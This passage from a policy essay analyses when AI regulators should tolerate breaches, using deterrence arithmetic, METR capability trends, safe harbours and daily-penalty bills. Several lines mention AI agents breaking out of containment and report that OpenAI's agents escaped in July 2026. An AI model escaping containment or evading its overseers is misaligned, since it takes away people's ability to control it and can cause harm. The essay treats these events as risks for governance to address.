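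When the regulator decides to wait, it doesn't know whether the late test will show that the model was harmless or that customers have had a dangerous model for a month. Waiting is therefore a gamble even if the model turns out to be harmless.

### Security, containment and release

Weak security may become obvious only after somebody steals a model or an agent breaks out, when it is too late for the regulator to reconsider. A thief can make unlimited copies of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A regulator that knowingly tolerated a poorly contained test could make the same mistake as the Enschede officials who legalised extra storage containers without understanding what was in the depot.

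No developer's security is perfect, however, and a regulator that punished every flaw would give engineers a reason not to write flaws down. The regulator could instead tolerate a known weakness for two weeks if the developer disconnects the affected system during that time. Like the limits on the wood shredder's hours and stockpile, this condition reduces the danger while the violation continues.

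Developers stand to gain most from doing too little risk reduction before release, because extra work delays sales. A developer that hosts its own model can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model within hours, although it can't undo an attack already carried out using the model. If it has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model.

The case for leniency here is that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that governance can reduce risk but not remove it, so regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures. If a firm followed official guidance, their enforcement policies often require only that it prevent a repetition. In practice, this turns an absolute duty into something like a duty of due diligence. That is sensible for a developer whose thorough tests missed a danger, but not for one that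 skipped the tests to release sooner and took sales from rivals that ran them.

### The deterrence condition for an early release

Suppose a developer with $30 billion in annual turnover would earn an extra $40 million by releasing a model before it has finished reducing the risks. The regulator has a 10 per cent chance of detecting the breach and can impose the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover, or $900 million. Apart from the 3 per cent, these figures are invented.

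Under full enforcement the expected fine is 0.1 × $900 million = $90 million, so

t* = 1 − 40/90 ≈ 0.56.

The regulator can tolerate about 56 per cent of the breaches it detects before early release becomes profitable. This limit, t*, depends heavily on the other figures. If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, t* falls to 11 per cent. If the chance of detection is below 4.4 per cent, early release is profitable even when the regulator fines every breach it finds. The Commission may also be reluctant to impose the maximum for a first offence. A fine of $300 million would reduce the expected penalty to $30 million, too little to deter the developer even without forbearance.

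SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation cannot deter this breach. The developer expects to pay at most $100,000 if the chance of detection is 10 per cent. Even if enforcement were certain, it would pay $1 million and keep $39 million. A court would have to find 40 separate violations to take away the whole gain. Forbearance would therefore hardly change the behaviour of a developer that considered only this penalty.

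Developers also care about their reputation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar condition to India's data-protection law and adds a reputational loss to the fine. In its example, compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, the fine is 2.5 billion and the reputational loss is 1 billion. The company complies if the chance of both a breach and a penalty is above 2.9 per cent. With fines that large, deterrence depends mainly on whether the regulator can detect breaches.

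If reputation matters, so does whether the regulator tolerates breaches openly. Suppose news of the early release would cost the developer $200 million in lost business. If the regulator tolerates breaches secretly, the developer suffers this loss only when the regulator fines it, and t* is 64 per cent. If the regulator announces every breach it finds, including those it tolerates, the developer complies when

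40 ≤ 0.1 × 200 + 0.1 × (1 − t) × 900,

and t* rises to 78 per cent. An open regulator can therefore afford to fine fewer developers. This works only if customers care about safety breaches, which they may not.

The condition also leaves out orders. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, and California is asking a court to make OpenAI change how it tests. Losing a popular product for several months could cost a developer more than any fine. But an order, like a fine, applies only to breaches that a regulator finds and decides to act on.

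Repeated dealings should help too, because a frontier AI developer releases a new model every few months. Scholz estimated that an average company values a dollar next year at about 80 cents. At the same rate, a dollar three months from now is worth about 95 cents, so a developer should care a lot about stricter treatment at its next release. A developer that expects the next few months to decide who dominates the market will care less, and may behave like Scholz's firm on the edge of bankruptcy.

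### How much changes during a year of leniency

A tolerated farm emits roughly the same amount of nitrogen at the end of the year as at the beginning, but AI models become much more capable. The evaluator METR measures this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. After m months, they have therefore grown by a factor of

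2^(m/3.6).

The amount of skilled work an AI agent can do alone would grow about 1.8 times during three months of leniency, 3.2 times during six months and 10 times during a full year. It would double ten times, growing by a factor of about 1,000, over the three extra years that the Dutch parliament gave the nitrogen farms, if the trend lasted that long. If a regulator gave a developer a year to fix its test environment, the developer might start the year with an agent that can do two hours of skilled work alone and end it with one that can do twenty, while the containment was still unrepaired.

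The trend seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. A change of that size would put a year's growth between about eightfold and thirteenfold. The time horizons of individual models were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

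Equal proportional increases in an AI system's time horizon do not always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For those systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, so increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Current models are well past that range, so the finding mainly changes how to interpret earlier progress.

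Time horizons also measure skill at software tasks, not danger, so a model with ten times the horizon isn't necessarily ten times as harmful, and its developer may guard it better. But a regulator that forgives a gap in containment has judged the risk from the models it knows about, and that judgement will soon be out of date. The regulator could tie its leniency to a named model and end it when the developer starts using a more capable one, even internally.

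Rapid change is also a reason to be lenient about outdated rules. A testing method written for last year's models may reveal nothing about this year's, and a regulator that insisted on it would waste its staff's time and the developer's. The regulator could accept a better test instead, as the Californian air-pollution agency did when it let a manufacturer change the oil it used rather than install a scrubber.

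### Could leniency make enforcement better?

Most of the new standards are untested, and regulators and developers are still learning which evaluations predict harm. An early fine could entrench a poor test because every developer would adopt the same test to be safe. But a regulator that ignores violations learns nothing about its standards. Christoph suggested that the AI Office could ask every company that signed the code of practice how it was meeting its commitments, to find gaps before they became accepted practice. The Office could publish the common mistakes and give everyone time to correct them before it fined anyone.

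Staff are scarce, which is a good reason to overlook trivial breaches. Suppose a regulator stops chasing late filings and moves those staff to model releases, raising the chance of detecting a violation there from 10 to 15 per cent. In the early-release example, the expected fine rises to $135 million and t* to 70 per cent. If the regulator instead enforces every rule less, detection falls and it has less room for leniency than before.

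An authority's inaction isn't forbearance if it has no power to enforce. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that five of the nine bodies it classed as dedicated AI regulators had no enforcement powers, including Britain's AI Security Institute.

The need for candour is a more persuasive reason for forbearance, because developers know far more about their models than outsiders do. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR extensive access to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster.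 A developer this careful with an assessor it invited in will probably be more guarded with a regulator that might sue it.

A regulator that trades leniency for candour can't easily check whether a developer has disclosed everything. A developer could report ten harmless incidents and keep quiet about an eleventh. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. The letter did not prove that any company had broken a reporting duty. Leniency is easier to defend if someone other than the developer can verify the reports, and METR's experience suggests that even an outside assessor needs a legal right to see the evidence and publish its findings.

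### How leniency could spread among rivals

Only a few companies train frontier models, and they watch one another closely. If a regulator lets one of them release a model without a promised test, the others will probably find out within days and, like the paper mills that saw another mill fined, draw conclusions about how strict the regulator is. Having so few companies to supervise also helps the regulator, because it can follow each one individually and explain to the others why it spared one of them. An agency that supervises thousands of factories can seldom do that.

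Competition makes leniency more likely to encourage further breaches, because one developer's breach can increase what another would gain from its own. Suppose a rival has released its model early and is taking a developer's customers. An early release is now worth $70 million to the developer instead of $40 million, because it would also win those customers back. The expected fine is still $90 million, so t* falls from 56 to 22 per cent. A regulator that tolerated 40 per cent of breaches would have deterred the developer before the rival's release, but not after it.

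A regulator could limit this effect by being lenient only about breaches that don't bring a release forward. It could also take back the profit from an early release and waive the rest of the fine. To do that, it would have to estimate what a few weeks' lead was worth. The developer would dispute the estimate, and the regulator could hardly make one without the developer's sales figures.

### Safe harbours for developers that report themselves

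*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for companies that discover a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it. These companies could receive a smaller penalty or none, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. The proposal closely resembles the EPA's Audit Policy.

In the early-release example, a reduced charge between $40 million (the gain) and $90 million (the expected fine) would encourage the developer to report without rewarding the breach. No charge could do both under SB 53. Even complete immunity would save the developer an expected $100,000 at most, so it would have little reason to report.

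*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests protecting developers that join a private oversight scheme from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing a model. Lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those with property damage below $500 million. Regulators could still fine developers that violate statutes. But people harmed by the model would lose a way to pressure the developer, which matters more if the regulator is already inclined to be lenient.

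### Published conditions and automatic triggers

A regulator could adapt the Dutch toleration decision. Suppose the AI Office finds that a developer never assessed the risk of a break-out for a model already on sale. It could publish a decision giving the developer 60 days to assess it, provided the developer tests agents only on computers without internet access. The decision would lapse immediately if the developer released a more capable model. If METR's trend continued, time horizons would grow by about half in those 60 days.

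If the Office published its decision to tolerate a violation, with an end date, outsiders could distinguish toleration from inaction and see whether the Office kept to its deadline. For a security weakness, the regulator would have to delay publication until the developer had fixed it, to avoid helping thieves. An end date would achieve little without a sanction the regulator was willing to use, as the nitrogen farms' extended deadline shows.

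Automatic triggers would give officials less discretion to delay enforcement. Prompt corrective action rules require bank supervisors to step in when a bank's capital falls below a set percentage, but there is no comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that the capabilities they track are getting harder to measure. If a particular test result triggered a sanction, developers would have a reason to avoid that test.

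Several proposals would give US officials stronger sanctions without making them automatic. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the government block the release of a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. After OpenAI's agents escaped in July, two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against a model that might cause catastrophic harm (Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch'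 bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

All of these proposals require an official to decide that a model is dangerous enough, and that official could hesitate as long as the Federal Reserve's examiners did over Silicon Valley Bank. The government would also need a way to find such models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counted 39 absolute prohibitions on AI, 27 of which had no means of detecting violations.

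Simpler triggers would be based on a developer's conduct. A missed deadline, a late incident report or a refusal to hand over documents could automatically open a formal investigation. These events are weaker evidence of danger than a good safety test would provide, but officials could recognise them at once and would have little to argue about.

### Daily penalties

In September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the US Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent on 29 September, but Ted Cruz blocked the request by objecting, since a single objection is enough to defeat it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

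An earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they complied with a federal evaluation programme. The text on congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million per day of violation. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged this high enough to hurt even the largest companies. The two senators were still pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

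Suppose the developer in the example earns its $40 million by releasing the model 60 days early, which is about $667,000 a day. Schatz and Warner's maximum penalty for a single violation would come to $15 million, so the breach would be profitable even if a penalty were certain. Hawley and Blumenthal's minimum penalty would come to $60 million, enough to deter the developer if the chance of a penalty were above 67 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, neither penalty would deter it.

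Daily penalties are more useful once the regulator has found the breach, because the developer then has to decide each day whether to continue. It would lose money by continuing at $1 million a day, but at $250,000 it would still make money unless the regulator could show at least three violations.

A regulator could combine daily penalties with forbearance by letting the penalty build up while the developer fixes the problem, then cancelling the debt if the developer finishes on time. A developer that stalled would owe more every day. Schatz and Warner's bill seems better suited to this than Hawley and Blumenthal's, because it sets a maximum penalty and lets officials ask for less. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's, a developer that was late with a document would owe at least $1 million a day. Officials might well think this disproportionate and do nothing, like Ayres and Braithwaite's broadcasting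 regulator.
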